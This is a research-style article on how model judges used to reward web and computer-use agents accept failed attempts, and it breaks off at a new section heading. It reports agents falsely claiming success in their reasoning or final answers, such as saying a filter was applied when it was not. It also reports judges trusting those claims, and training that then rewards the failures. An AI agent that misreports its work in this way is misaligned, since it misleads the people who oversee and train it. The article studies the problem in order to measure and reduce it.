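# False success signals from model judges in training web and computer-use agents

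## Training web agents when no program can check the result

A web agent is a language model that carries out a user's instruction by operating a browser. It receives the page as a screenshot or text, then clicks, types or scrolls, and repeats this until it decides the task is finished. A computer-use agent works the same way on desktop or phone apps. Developers train these agents by letting them attempt many tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeeded. On public websites, a program can seldom check which attempts succeeded, so developers give the record of each attempt to a second model, called the judge, and train on its verdicts. When the judge accepts a failed attempt, training rewards the agent for whatever it did in that attempt.

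### One task and its record

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares model judges' verdicts with expert labels on 1,302 attempts by web agents. In one attempt, the agent was told to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box, from the Cereals category of an online shop. It put the right product, a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs, in the cart, told the user which cereal it had found, and stopped without placing an order. The judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal and marked the attempt as a success.

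The record that the judge works from is the trajectory. Lù and colleagues define it as a sequence

$$o_1,\,(r_1,a_1),\,o_2,\,(r_2,a_2),\,\ldots,\,(r_{n-1},a_{n-1}),\,o_n$$

in which $o_i$ is what the browser showed at step $i$, $a_i$ is the action the agent took there, and $r_i$ is the reasoning it wrote before acting. Each observation holds a screenshot and two text versions of the page: the DOM tree, which is the browser's own structured copy, and a leaner accessibility tree derived from it. Many agents also end with a written answer to the user.

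The observations come from the website, but the agent writes the reasoning and the final answer, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that either is true. In the cereal attempt, the observations could not have included an order confirmation, because there was no order.

### Why a program can seldom decide

The cereal shop belonged to VisualWebArena, a set of websites that researchers host on their own machines. Because they have access to the shop's order database, they can write a programmatic check, code that looks for an order for the right cereal. On a live shop, only the retailer has that access, and the trainer has to rely on what the browser displays.

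A trainer could still write rules about the display, such as a web address the agent must reach or a string its answer must contain, but these rules become outdated as websites change. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Weblica*, describe the constant change of the web as one reason why training data for visual web agents is hard to scale. A shop's homepage may show different products on every visit, as Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) note in *WebGym*, so the same sequence of actions can end in different places. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, randomly sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a dataset of web tasks published in 2023, and found that 47 percent were either no longer valid or had outdated reference trajectories.

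Even if websites never changed, many tasks would have more than one acceptable outcome. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, and only 22.3 percent of them have a fixed "golden" answer. The others asked for summaries, had too many correct answers to list, or depended on live information such as flight prices. In WebGym, a training collection of nearly 300,000 tasks, a reference answer overrides the judge wherever the source benchmark supplied one. But Bai and colleagues name only two such benchmarks as examples, and these contributed 1,266 and 87 of the starting tasks. Many web tasks are not questions, so they have no answer to match.

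Programmatic checks also make mistakes, but they mostly reject successful attempts, while judges tend to accept failed ones. Asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, an agent replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The official check required the bare name and failed the attempt. Over the whole benchmark, Lù and colleagues found that rule-based checks recognised only 55.9 percent of the attempts that experts counted as successes. So there is a case for model judges even on some sites where code could check the result, since a judge can accept an answer in a form that nobody anticipated.

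### Task, attempt, verdict, update

Training with a judge repeats four stages, illustrated here with WebGym because Bai and colleagues kept its method simple. First, the system draws a task from the collection. Second, the agent, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model (Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct), attempts the task on the live website until it gives an answer or runs out of steps. In the best run, the limit was 10, 20 or 30 steps depending on the task's difficulty, according to the supplement to *WebGym*. Third, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the trajectory and returns an outcome reward, a single score for the whole attempt (1 for success, 0 for failure). Fourth, the system updates the agent's weights, and the loop repeats with the updated agent.

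Two kinds of update are common. The simpler is rejection fine-tuning, in which developers collect a batch of attempts, discard those the judge rejected, and train the agent to imitate the rest. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an early, similar method on iPhone apps. They sampled 737 trajectories from an agent called CogAgent and kept only the individual steps that a judge had marked as progress, rather than whole attempts. CogAgent completed 8 of 52 test tasks before training, 11 after training on all its own steps, and 14 after training on the filtered steps. The three-task difference is small, but a larger experiment on Android had a similar result: of 96 test tasks, 15 were completed before training, about 19 after training without the filter, and 26 after training with it, with the last two figures averaged over three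 runs. An imperfect judge can evidently provide a useful training signal, which is why developers tolerate its errors.

The other update is reinforcement learning with the 0/1 outcome reward. Bai and colleagues used REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms of this kind, and wrote the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t},\mathcal{T})\right)\cdot \mathbb{1}\left[R(o_{0:\tau},\mathcal{T})=1\right]\right]$$

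Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a task drawn from the collection, and $\pi_\theta$ is the agent with weights $\theta$, which assigns a probability to each possible action. The term inside the sum is the log-probability of the action $a_t$ the agent took at step $t$, given the task and everything it had observed up to then. The attempt ended at step $\tau$, and $R$ is the outcome reward. The last factor equals 1 if the reward is 1, and 0 otherwise.

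An attempt with ten accepted actions thus adds ten log-probabilities to the objective, and the update makes each of those actions more likely in the situation where the agent took it. A rejected attempt adds nothing. Bai and colleagues note that this is equivalent to filtered imitation carried out online, so reinforcement learning in this form is nearly the same as rejection fine-tuning on fresh attempts from the current agent. The two methods differ more once the trainer subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, because the update then makes the actions in rejected attempts less likely. Bai and colleagues expected a baseline to improve results but left it out to make training stable and experiments faster.

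$R$ is meant to record whether the attempt succeeded, but in practice it is usually the judge's verdict. If the cereal attempt had occurred in such a run, training on this objective would have made every action in it more likely, including the decision to stop at the cart.

### What the judge reads

A judge can only catch a failure that is visible in its input. Designs differ mainly in how much of the agent's trajectory they show the judge, and two designs from early 2024 shaped later ones. Both used GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current judges, but researchers still used both for comparison in 2025.

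Pan and colleagues gave the judge the instruction, the list of actions, the agent's reply to the user and only the last screenshot. In a second version, one model described that screenshot and a text-only model gave the verdict. They did not show the first model the instruction, because when it saw the instruction it more often reported things that fit the task but were not on the screen. Accounts differ on whether this judge reads the agent's reasoning. The original prompt has no place for it, but Lù and colleagues, who rebuilt the judge with a newer model, describe its input as the agent's thoughts and actions and the final state of the browser.

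The WebVoyager judge of He and colleagues received the task, the agent's final answer and either the last few screenshots or all of them, but no list of actions. Its agreement with human labels on 300 tasks rose from 75.3 percent with one screenshot to 85.3 percent with the full set. Pan and colleagues had seen no gain from earlier screens in preliminary tests, and suspected that the models of the time handled long inputs poorly. The two results may be compatible, because Pan and colleagues' judge had the action list as a partial record of what happened before the last screen, while the WebVoyager judge had only the earlier screenshots.

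Xue and colleagues objected to both designs. The last screenshot alone leaves out intermediate steps that may decide the matter, and a long trajectory's worth of screenshots can overflow the model's input. Their own judge, WebJudge, works in three stages:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, the requirements that any success must meet. For a restaurant search these might be the location and the minimum rating.
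2. The model describes each screenshot, scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5, and keeps those at or above a threshold.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure.

| Judge | Screenshots | Actions | Agent's reasoning | Agent's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Last one | Yes | Not in the original prompt | Yes |
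| He and colleagues, 2024 | Last few or all | No | No | Yes |
| Xue and colleagues, 2025 | Selected for relevance | Yes | No | No |

WebJudge deliberately omits the agent's reasoning and final answer because some agents do not provide them, and because Xue and colleagues observed that final answers often contained invented statements that misled the evaluation. As a result, when a user asks for a number, the judge can confirm that the right page was on the screen but not that the agent reported the right number from it. WebGym's judge also selects screenshots, but it reads the final answer too and checks both against a list of criteria written for each task.

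A training run may need verdicts on tens of thousands of attempts, so the cost of judging also matters. WebJudge's second stage calls a model once for every screenshot. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small model for that stage, which left two calls to a large model per attempt.

Giving a judge more input does not guarantee a better verdict. Lù and colleagues designed their own judges, which read the goal, every action with the agent's reasoning, and the final page. A purchase needs a checkout, and a judge reading the list of actions could have noticed that it contained none.

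### Counting the errors

A judge produces a false positive when it marks a failed attempt as a success, as it did with the cereal attempt, and a false negative when it marks a successful attempt as a failure. The following invented counts illustrate both errors in 100 attempts by an agent that succeeds one time in five.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 18 | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
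| Attempt failed | 12 (false positives) | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts, here 12 of 80, or 15 percent. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, here 18 of 30, or 60 percent. The two are easy to confuse. Lù and colleagues report that all their judges had precision below 70 percent and describe this as 30 percent of trajectories being wrongly marked successful, but the 30 percent is a share of only the accepted trajectories.

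The judge in the table agrees with the truth on 86 of 100 attempts, which is about the level of agreement with humans that He and colleagues and Xue and colleagues reported for their judges. Yet 40 percent of the attempts the agent would imitate in this example are failures, because failures are common. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, reads 100 attempts by an agent that succeeds 60 times. It accepts 54 of the 60 successes and 6 of the 40 failures, so its precision is 90 percent. If the judge's error rates stay constant as the agent improves, the agent gets the largest share of failures in its training data early on, when it is weakest. The error rates may change, however, because a better agent also fails in different ways.

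Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm depends on how the judge is used. Pan and colleagues also let an agent retry tasks that the judge had marked as failed. Their preliminary results suggested that false negatives were worse in this setting, because an agent made to redo a finished task nearly always spoiled it. In training with the WebGym objective, a false negative discards a good example, while a false positive adds a bad one to the attempts the agent imitates. Bai and colleagues therefore preferred a strict judge, even though it would reject some successful attempts.

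Precision counts every false positive equally, but the 12 in the table may have little in common. One may come from a price that the judge misread once, on a page the agent will never visit again. Others may all be attempts that stopped at the cart, and rewarding each of them trains the agent to stop there. The effect on the trained agent depends on which false positives recur in a form it can learn, and which of the learned behaviours last.

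## How often judges accept failed attempts

Researchers measure a judge's false positives on attempts that people have already labeled as successes or failures. Several groups published collections of such attempts in 2025 and 2026, and judges accepted between about 1 percent and 60 percent of the failed ones. Much of that range is due to differences in the judge's design and the model it runs on. The rate also depends on the agent, the tasks and the people who labeled the attempts, so a figure from one collection is at best a rough guide to the rate in a new training run.

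### Precision on AgentRewardBench

AgentRewardBench, which includes the cereal attempt, contains 1,302 attempts by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen2.5-VL. Lù and colleagues ran the agents on 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks, which cover shopping, forums, maps, office software and open-ended web research. Six experts, who knew the tasks from their own research on web agents, marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

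The researchers then compared 12 judges with those labels. Two were versions of the judge by Pan and colleagues, one came from NNetNav, and nine were variants of the researchers' own simpler judge, with different underlying models and the final page given as either a screenshot or text. GPT-4o reading the final page as text had the highest precision, 69.8 percent, and NNetNav's judge had the lowest, 52.5 percent. Recall, the share of successful attempts that a judge accepts, ranged from 71.5 to 89.8 percent.

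The false positive rates behind these figures depend on how many attempts succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports 356 successes in the expert labels, or 27 percent. At that success rate, the best judge accepts about 33 of every 100 attempts, 23 of them successes and 10 failures. Since 73 attempts failed, its false positive rate is about 14 percent. The same calculation gives 28 percent for NNetNav's judge.

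Errors of this size can reverse the ranking of two agents. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the experts judged that the GPT-4o agent completed 42.3 percent of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3 percent. The best model judge's figures were 50.0 percent for GPT-4o and 52.6 percent for Qwen2.5-VL.

WebJudge, the three-stage judge of Xue and colleagues, later did better on the same attempts, with a precision of 73.7 percent using GPT-4o and 82.0 percent using o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. But the o4-mini version had low recall, especially on WorkArena++, a benchmark of multi-step office tasks. The published rates imply that it accepted about ten attempts there, nine of them correctly, while the experts had found about 52 successes. Keeping only those ten for training would give nearly clean data but discard more than four-fifths of the good examples.

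Xue and colleagues also compared judges on their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled every attempt by each of six agents. WebJudge agreed with these labels on 83.6 percent of attempts with GPT-4o and on 85.7 percent with o4-mini. WebVoyager's judge, by He and colleagues, agreed on 73.9 and 78.7 percent with the same two models, respectively.

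An agreement rate does not show whether a judge is lenient or strict. WebJudge overestimated the success rate of all six agents by an average of 7.8 percentage points when it used GPT-4o, and underestimated all six by an average of 3.8 points when it used o4-mini. The instructions and procedure were the same, so changing the model reversed the direction of the error.

### False positive rates on CUAVerifierBench

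CUAVerifierBench, which Rosset and colleagues released in April 2026, directly reports false positive and false negative rates, which are easier to compare across collections than precision or agreement. All its attempts come from Fara-7B, a small computer-use model from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled an internal set of 140 attempts at tasks from the WebTailBench benchmark. Outside annotators under the company Browserbase labelled an external set of 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. Both groups mainly judged whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

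Rosset and colleagues built the benchmark to test their own judge, the Universal Verifier. Before reading an attempt, the verifier writes scoring criteria based on the task. It then finds the screenshots relevant to each criterion, and if a screenshot contradicts the agent's claims, it relies on the screenshot. Judging a typical attempt with 47 screenshots takes 65 model calls.

| Judge | Model | False positive rate, internal | False negative rate, internal | False positive rate, external | False negative rate, external |
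|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

With its usual model, WebVoyager's judge accepted about half of the failed attempts across the two sets, and WebJudge accepted between a fifth and two-fifths. The Universal Verifier accepted very few failed attempts but also rejected nearly a third of the successful ones.

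Its internal figure of 0.01 is probably too low for new tasks. The first author used the internal set to develop the judge over three weeks and 32 experiments, checking its agreement with human labels each time. The set is also small, with about 59 failed attempts implied by the reported rates. A judge that accepted none of 59 could still have an underlying false positive rate of around 5 percent. The external figure of 0.08 is a better guide, although there is a different problem with its labels, discussed below.

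Precision also transferred poorly between the two sets. The published scores imply that WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o had a precision of about 70 percent on the internal set and about 22 percent on the external one. Most of the drop comes from the agent's success rate, which was about 58 percent on the internal tasks and 17 percent on the external ones. A trainer who measured this judge on the easier internal tasks would expect about three in ten accepted attempts to be failures, but on the harder external tasks nearly eight in ten would be.

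### A newer model or a better procedure

WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge ran on older models than the Universal Verifier, so Rosset and colleagues also tested both with GPT-5.2. On the internal set, the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge fell from 0.45 to 0.10, while its false negative rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. Out of 100 such attempts, the judge would accept about 63 with the older model, including 19 failures, and about 37 with GPT-5.2, including 4 failures. That may be a good tradeoff for rejection fine-tuning, because a much smaller share of the accepted attempts are failures.

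Rosset and colleagues measured the improvement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On the internal set, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.43 for WebVoyager's judge and fell from 0.44 to 0.33 for WebJudge. The Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.64. Rosset and colleagues concluded that the verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from the stronger model.

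Rosset and colleagues' own results support a weaker conclusion, that the Universal Verifier's procedure helps with each model but reached a near-zero false positive rate only with a recent one. On the external set, the newer model cut the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge from 0.60 to 0.28, while the false negative rate rose only from 0.12 to 0.18. Rosset and colleagues also ran the entire Universal Verifier on older models. With GPT-4o, it accepted 36 percent of the failures in the internal set, not far below the 45 percent that WebVoyager's judge accepted with the same model. With o4-mini, it accepted 15 percent, compared with 22 percent for WebJudge.

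### What the errors do to a reported score

The WebVoyager benchmark's own judge gives Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6 percent. When Rosset and colleagues scored the attempts with the Universal Verifier, the rate was 37.9 percent. An agent built on GPT-5 scored 90.6 percent with the first judge and 71.0 percent with the second. The lower figures also come from a model judge that rejects many real successes, so they are not reliable measures of the true success rates. Published error rates allow a rough estimate of those rates.

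Let $p$ be the share of attempts that really succeeded, $\alpha$ the judge's false positive rate and $\beta$ its false negative rate. The judge accepts a share $1-\beta$ of the successes and a share $\alpha$ of the failures, so the success rate it reports is

$$q = p\,(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha .$$

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 200 of them. The table below applies to these attempts the external-set error rates of WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o and of the Universal Verifier.

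| | WebVoyager's judge ($\alpha=0.60$, $\beta=0.12$) | Universal Verifier ($\alpha=0.08$, $\beta=0.31$) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted, of 200 | 176 | 138 |
| Failures accepted, of 800 | 480 | 64 |
| Reported success rate | 65.6% | 20.2% |
| Precision | 27% | 68% |

The Universal Verifier misses 62 successes and accepts 64 failures, so the success rate it reports is almost exactly right. But a training set filtered by it would lack those 62 successes, and the 64 failures would make up about a third of the attempts the agent would imitate. To reach 90 percent precision at this success rate, with the same false negative rate, the judge would have to accept fewer than 2 percent of failures. If the agent succeeded only one time in twenty, the limit would be about 0.4 percent.

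Solving the equation for $p$ gives an estimate of the true success rate:

$$p = \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. In the example, it recovers the true rate of 20 percent from either judge's report. With the error rates from the external set, it changes Fara-7B's two WebVoyager scores from 74.6 percent to about 52 percent and from 37.9 percent to about 49 percent. The original scores were 37 points apart, but both corrected scores imply that the agent succeeded about half the time.

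That agreement may be partly luck, because the error rates come from different tasks. With the internal-set rates, the same two scores become about 95 and 55 percent. The correction is especially sensitive to error when the judge is lenient. For WebVoyager's judge, it divides by about 0.3, so any sampling error in the reported rate grows more than threefold. Anyone who relies on the correction needs a sample of human labels from the same agent on the same kind of task.

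Even if the judge's error rates are known exactly, the correction gives only totals. A trainer can use it to estimate that about 480 of the 656 accepted attempts in the example are failures, but rejection fine-tuning requires identifying which ones. If the trainer discarded 480 at random, still only about 27 percent of the remaining 176 would be successes.

Rosset and colleagues also have some evidence on whether error rates change as an agent improves. They compared each benchmark's own judge with the Universal Verifier on attempts by both agents. Of the attempts that the Universal Verifier rejected, WebVoyager's judge accepted 60 percent of Fara-7B's and 72 percent of the GPT-5 agent's. For WebJudge on Online-Mind2Web, the figures were 23 and 49 percent. A stronger agent's failures may be harder to recognise. The Universal Verifier also rejects some real successes, and a stronger agent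 has more of them, so some of the GPT-5 agent's rejected attempts were probably successes that the other judges correctly accepted.

### How reliable the human labels are

All these error rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct. In AgentRewardBench, which measured agreement only for the GPT-4o agent on WebArena, a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3 percent of attempts. Agreement was lower on the external set of CUAVerifierBench, where two annotators working independently gave the same outcome label to 79.6 percent of attempts. If people disagree about one attempt in five, a judge that disagrees with them equally often may be no worse than another person.

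People also miss failures. Rosset and colleagues drew a random sample of 30 AgentRewardBench attempts that the original experts had marked as successes and in which the agent had stopped on its own. Their annotator judged 8 of the 30 to be failures. In one, the task was to open the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had opened one with a phone screenshot. By that count, the experts' precision was 73 percent. Rosset and colleagues call the other 27 percent a false positive rate, although it is a share of the attempts marked as successes, not of the actual failures. With only 30 attempts, the true share of mistaken successes could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 44 percent, and the annotator was one person applying a different team's stricter guidelines. If the annotator was right, the judges' precision on AgentRewardBench is lower than the published figures, because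 some acceptances counted as correct were errors the judges shared with the experts.

A larger test of the labels used the external set of CUAVerifierBench. Annotators first labeled each outcome without help, then read the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 outcome labels, about one in six, 31 of them from success to failure.

Some of the changes clearly corrected mistakes. One task asked for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator first accepted the attempt because the agent had set the filters properly, then learned from the judge's reasons that a cheaper car was visible in the results. But the procedure also encouraged annotators to defer to the judge, because they read a confident, detailed argument and then had to say whether they agreed. Of the 34 changes, 33 brought the label into line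 with the judge's verdict. The study had no group of annotators who saw equally detailed arguments for the wrong verdict, which could have helped separate correction from influence.

The difference matters because the external-set figures in the table above use the labels that people gave after reading the verdict. Against their first, independent labels, the Universal Verifier's false positive rate was 0.05 and its false negative rate was 0.62. Its false positive rate is therefore low under either set of labels, but the share of real successes it rejects is nearly two-thirds under the first labels and about a third under the later ones. The reported figures also imply that the annotators counted about 28 percent of the attempts as successes at first and only about 16 percent afterwards. When they changed an attempt's label from success to failure, any other judge that had accepted it was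 charged with a false positive, so the rates of 0.60 for WebVoyager's judge and 0.40 for WebJudge may be somewhat too high.

### Phones and desktops in 2026

Studies of phone agents with newer models have less one-sided results. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 attempts by four agents on Android tasks in 68 apps. Nine graduate students labelled 52.8 percent of the attempts as successful, with 88.4 percent agreement between pairs of annotators. The researchers then combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracies ranged from 76.4 to 90.9 percent.

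As a group, these judges had no strong lean towards leniency. Their precision and recall imply that 16 of the 30 accepted more attempts than had succeeded, 13 accepted fewer, and one accepted the right number. Whether a judge was lenient or strict depended heavily on its model. All six judges running on Qwen2.5-VL-72B were lenient, and all six running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were strict. False positive rates, calculated from the same figures, ranged from about 6 percent to about 40 percent.

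The attempts that were hardest to judge showed the same split. Wang and colleagues looked for attempts that at least four of the five methods from earlier work had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini they found 48, of which 30 were successes that the judges had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B they found 78, of which 71 were failures that the judges had accepted.

Their results also bear on whether a judge's model or its method matters more. A simple method, in which the judge read up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots, had the highest accuracy with three of the five models. Across all 30 judges, the method explained 49 percent of the variation in accuracy and the model 21 percent. Without the two weakest methods, the method explained 11 percent and the model 49 percent. A poor method can evidently make a good model judge badly, but on phones the more elaborate methods gained little over a sensible simple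 one. The researchers did not test the Universal Verifier, so these results do not contradict the gains that Rosset and colleagues measured on websites.

Wang and colleagues also measured how well each judge's success rates reproduced the human ranking of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. The quality of a judge's ranking did not correlate with its precision, but had a correlation of 0.90 with its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. As in the worked example, a judge can be good at reporting success rates without being good at selecting training data.

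In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) compared a judge based on GPT-5.4 Mini with human labels on 128 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks on simulated iPhones. The judge agreed with the labels on about 89 percent of attempts, with a kappa of 0.77. They also tested a version that scored each screenshot separately against a list of criteria and counted a criterion as met if any screenshot appeared to meet it. This version wrongly credited 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that read the whole attempt. The rule for combining scores makes such leniency likely because later screenshots cannot undo a mistaken acceptance. If a judge had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly crediting a criterion on each screenshot, it would credit that criterion in about 39 percent of attempts with 50 screenshots.

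*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 long desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals and asked judges which of them an agent had completed. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting matched the human verdict on 94.1 percent of subgoals, and a second human matched it on 95.6 percent. Tasks averaged 9.2 subgoals, so the judge could still be wrong more often about whether a whole task was complete. It differed from people much more on whether a subgoal was possible. Human annotators marked the current subgoal as infeasible in 15.3 percent of their labels, while the judge did so in only 5.1 percent. With reasoning switched off, the same model did so in 9.7 percent, so reasoning moved it further from the human rate.

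## Judges that trust the agent's own account

A judge may see both the agent's reasoning and its final answer, and either can misdescribe what happened. If the judge accepts the description without checking it against the pages, it can pass a failed attempt that the agent wrongly reports as a success. But judges also accept many failed attempts when researchers remove the agent's reasoning from the input, so trust in the agent's text is only part of the problem. The rest is a more general leniency, which needs a different remedy.

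### Claims in the agent's reasoning

In one AgentRewardBench task, the user wanted a search filter that included a particular ID. The agent tried several times to apply the filter and failed, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge, based on GPT-4o, repeated the claim in its explanation, writing that the agent had "applied the filter to extract entries", and marked the attempt as a success even though there was no filter on the page.

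Lù and colleagues describe a similar case in which the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it was in the requested position, and the judge concluded that the agent had reached the correct page. A product's own page does not show its position in the grid, so a judge that reads only the final page must rely on the agent's statement.

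Such statements are often true, so they are useful evidence on average. Lù and colleagues tested a version of their GPT-4o mini judge that saw only the goal, the actions and the agent's reasoning, without any view of the page. Its precision was 60.7 percent, while a judge that accepted every attempt would have scored about 27 percent. Adding the final screenshot raised precision only to 64.5 percent. At the benchmark's success rate, this corresponds to a drop in the false positive rate from about 18 to 16 percent. The judge evidently based most of its verdicts on the actions and the reasoning, although the experiment does not separate the two.

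The judge's input doesn't show which of the agent's statements came from the page and which the agent made up. "The filter is applied" reads the same in both cases, and only the right screenshot can show whether it is true. Lù and colleagues add that language models easily agree with an agent's reasoning even when it is wrong, a tendency earlier research had found in other settings. Their cases are individual examples, but a January 2026 study found more generally that judges accept more failed attempts when the agent's written reasoning overstates its progress.

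A comparison by Xue and colleagues is consistent with this. They used GPT-4o to run two judges on attempts by the same three agents. The judge from the AgentTrek project, which relies on the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, agreed with human labels on 66.9 percent of attempts, while WebJudge, which does not read the reasoning, averaged about 85 percent. The judges also differ in their instructions and how they handle screenshots, so the reasoning may account for only part of the gap.

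### Claims in the final answer

WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer but not its reasoning. Xue and colleagues found that invented statements in these answers often caused false positives and were a main reason for the judge's low agreement with human labels on Online-Mind2Web. They suggest that the same error may have inflated the high scores developers reported on the WebVoyager benchmark. The developers of Browser Use, for example, scored their agent with this judge.

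The judge could have checked the answers against screenshots, so access to the evidence was not enough. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. On a page of classified advertisements, the user asked for the location of an item with a Black Friday logo in its picture. The agent answered "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)" without opening any advertisement. The judge accepted this and wrote that the location appeared on the product page, which the agent had never visited. The answer happened to be correct, so the benchmark's programmatic check also passed the attempt. But the judge had no evidence for the answer and might also have accepted a wrong one.

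People sometimes make this mistake too. One annotator who labelled attempts for Rosset and colleagues gave an agent credit for listing the services at several UPS locations, because the services sounded normal for UPS. The annotator then rechecked the screenshots and found that none showed those services.

### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues use the term "agreement bias" for the tendency of model judges to approve flawed agent behaviour. They measured it on about 1,300 attempts at tasks from VisualWebArena and from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The VisualWebArena agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded in 47 percent of its attempts, and the OSWorld agent, UI-TARS-1.5, succeeded in 22 percent. The judges received the series of screenshots and actions from each attempt, without the agent's reasoning, and classified the attempt as a success, partial success or failure. The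 researchers counted a verdict of partial success as a rejection.

The researchers used the benchmarks' programmatic checks to determine the true outcomes, after correcting errors in the VisualWebArena checks. The corrected VisualWebArena checks agreed with AgentRewardBench's human labels on 98 percent of attempts.

The main measure was the failure detection rate, the share of failed attempts that a judge rejects, which equals one minus the false positive rate. It ranged from 34 to 78 percent across 14 judges, which used models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta. Several judges did worse than the "as low as 50%" in Andrade and colleagues' summary of the problem. On VisualWebArena, the weakest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, detected 26 percent of failures, and the best, GPT-5, detected 71 percent. All 14 judges accepted at least 80 percent of the real successes.

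Common ways of getting better answers from a model helped little. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Method | Successes accepted, VisualWebArena | Failures detected, VisualWebArena | Successes accepted, OSWorld | Failures detected, OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation, then one of three labels | 90% | 47% | 97% | 63% |
| Same, with only success or failure | 90% | 36% | 99% | 61% |
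| Most common of eight verdicts | 92% | 48% | 97% | 62% |
| Extended reasoning | 90% | 55% | 95% | 73% |
| Extended reasoning, most common of eight | 91% | 55% | 95% | 71% |

Majority voting removes random errors, but it reinforces errors that the model makes more often than not. If each verdict on a failed attempt had an independent 40 percent chance of being correct, the majority of nine verdicts would be correct only about 27 percent of the time. Extended reasoning did help, by 8 points on VisualWebArena and 10 on OSWorld, but the judge still accepted 45 percent of the failures on VisualWebArena. Andrade and colleagues found that judges often justified wrong verdicts in their explanations.

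The choice of labels mattered more than voting. With only two labels, detection on VisualWebArena fell by 11 points, probably because the judge could no longer label doubtful attempts as partial successes. Several common judges use only two labels, so a trainer could try offering three and rewarding only attempts that get the top one.

Other changes to the wording did not remove the bias. Andrade and colleagues tried 28 scoring templates, including numerical scales, shuffled options and an "uncertain" label, which the judges rarely chose. On one 1-to-10 scale, the judge gave 74 percent of attempts a score at the very top, although only 47 percent had succeeded. A stricter cut-off cannot separate attempts with the same score. Platt scaling, a standard way to turn scores into calibrated probabilities, raised detection only from 37 to 40 percent, even though the researchers fitted it to 605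 attempts with known outcomes.

Agreement bias also depends on how capable the agent is relative to the judge. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 63 percent of failures by an agent built on GPT-4o, which succeeded 31 percent of the time. It detected only 47 percent of failures by a stronger agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the older Gemini 2.0 Flash judged that stronger agent, detection fell to 28 percent. If the same pattern holds within a training run, a fixed judge will accept a growing share of failures as the agent improves.

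The accepted attempts may still contain a smaller share of failures, because the agent also succeeds more often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the published rates imply a precision of about 49 percent on the GPT-4o agent's attempts and 60 percent on the stronger agent's. If the judge's detection rate had stayed the same, precision would have reached about 68 percent, so the judge's growing leniency cancelled nearly half of the potential gain.

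Short failures were the hardest to detect. On OSWorld, three judges detected an average of 41 percent of failures that took ten steps or fewer, but 89 percent of those that took more than 30. Andrade and colleagues attribute the difference to agents drifting visibly off course in long attempts, for example by repeatedly opening irrelevant applications. Benchmarks with many long failures can make a judge look better than it is.

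### Leniency without deference

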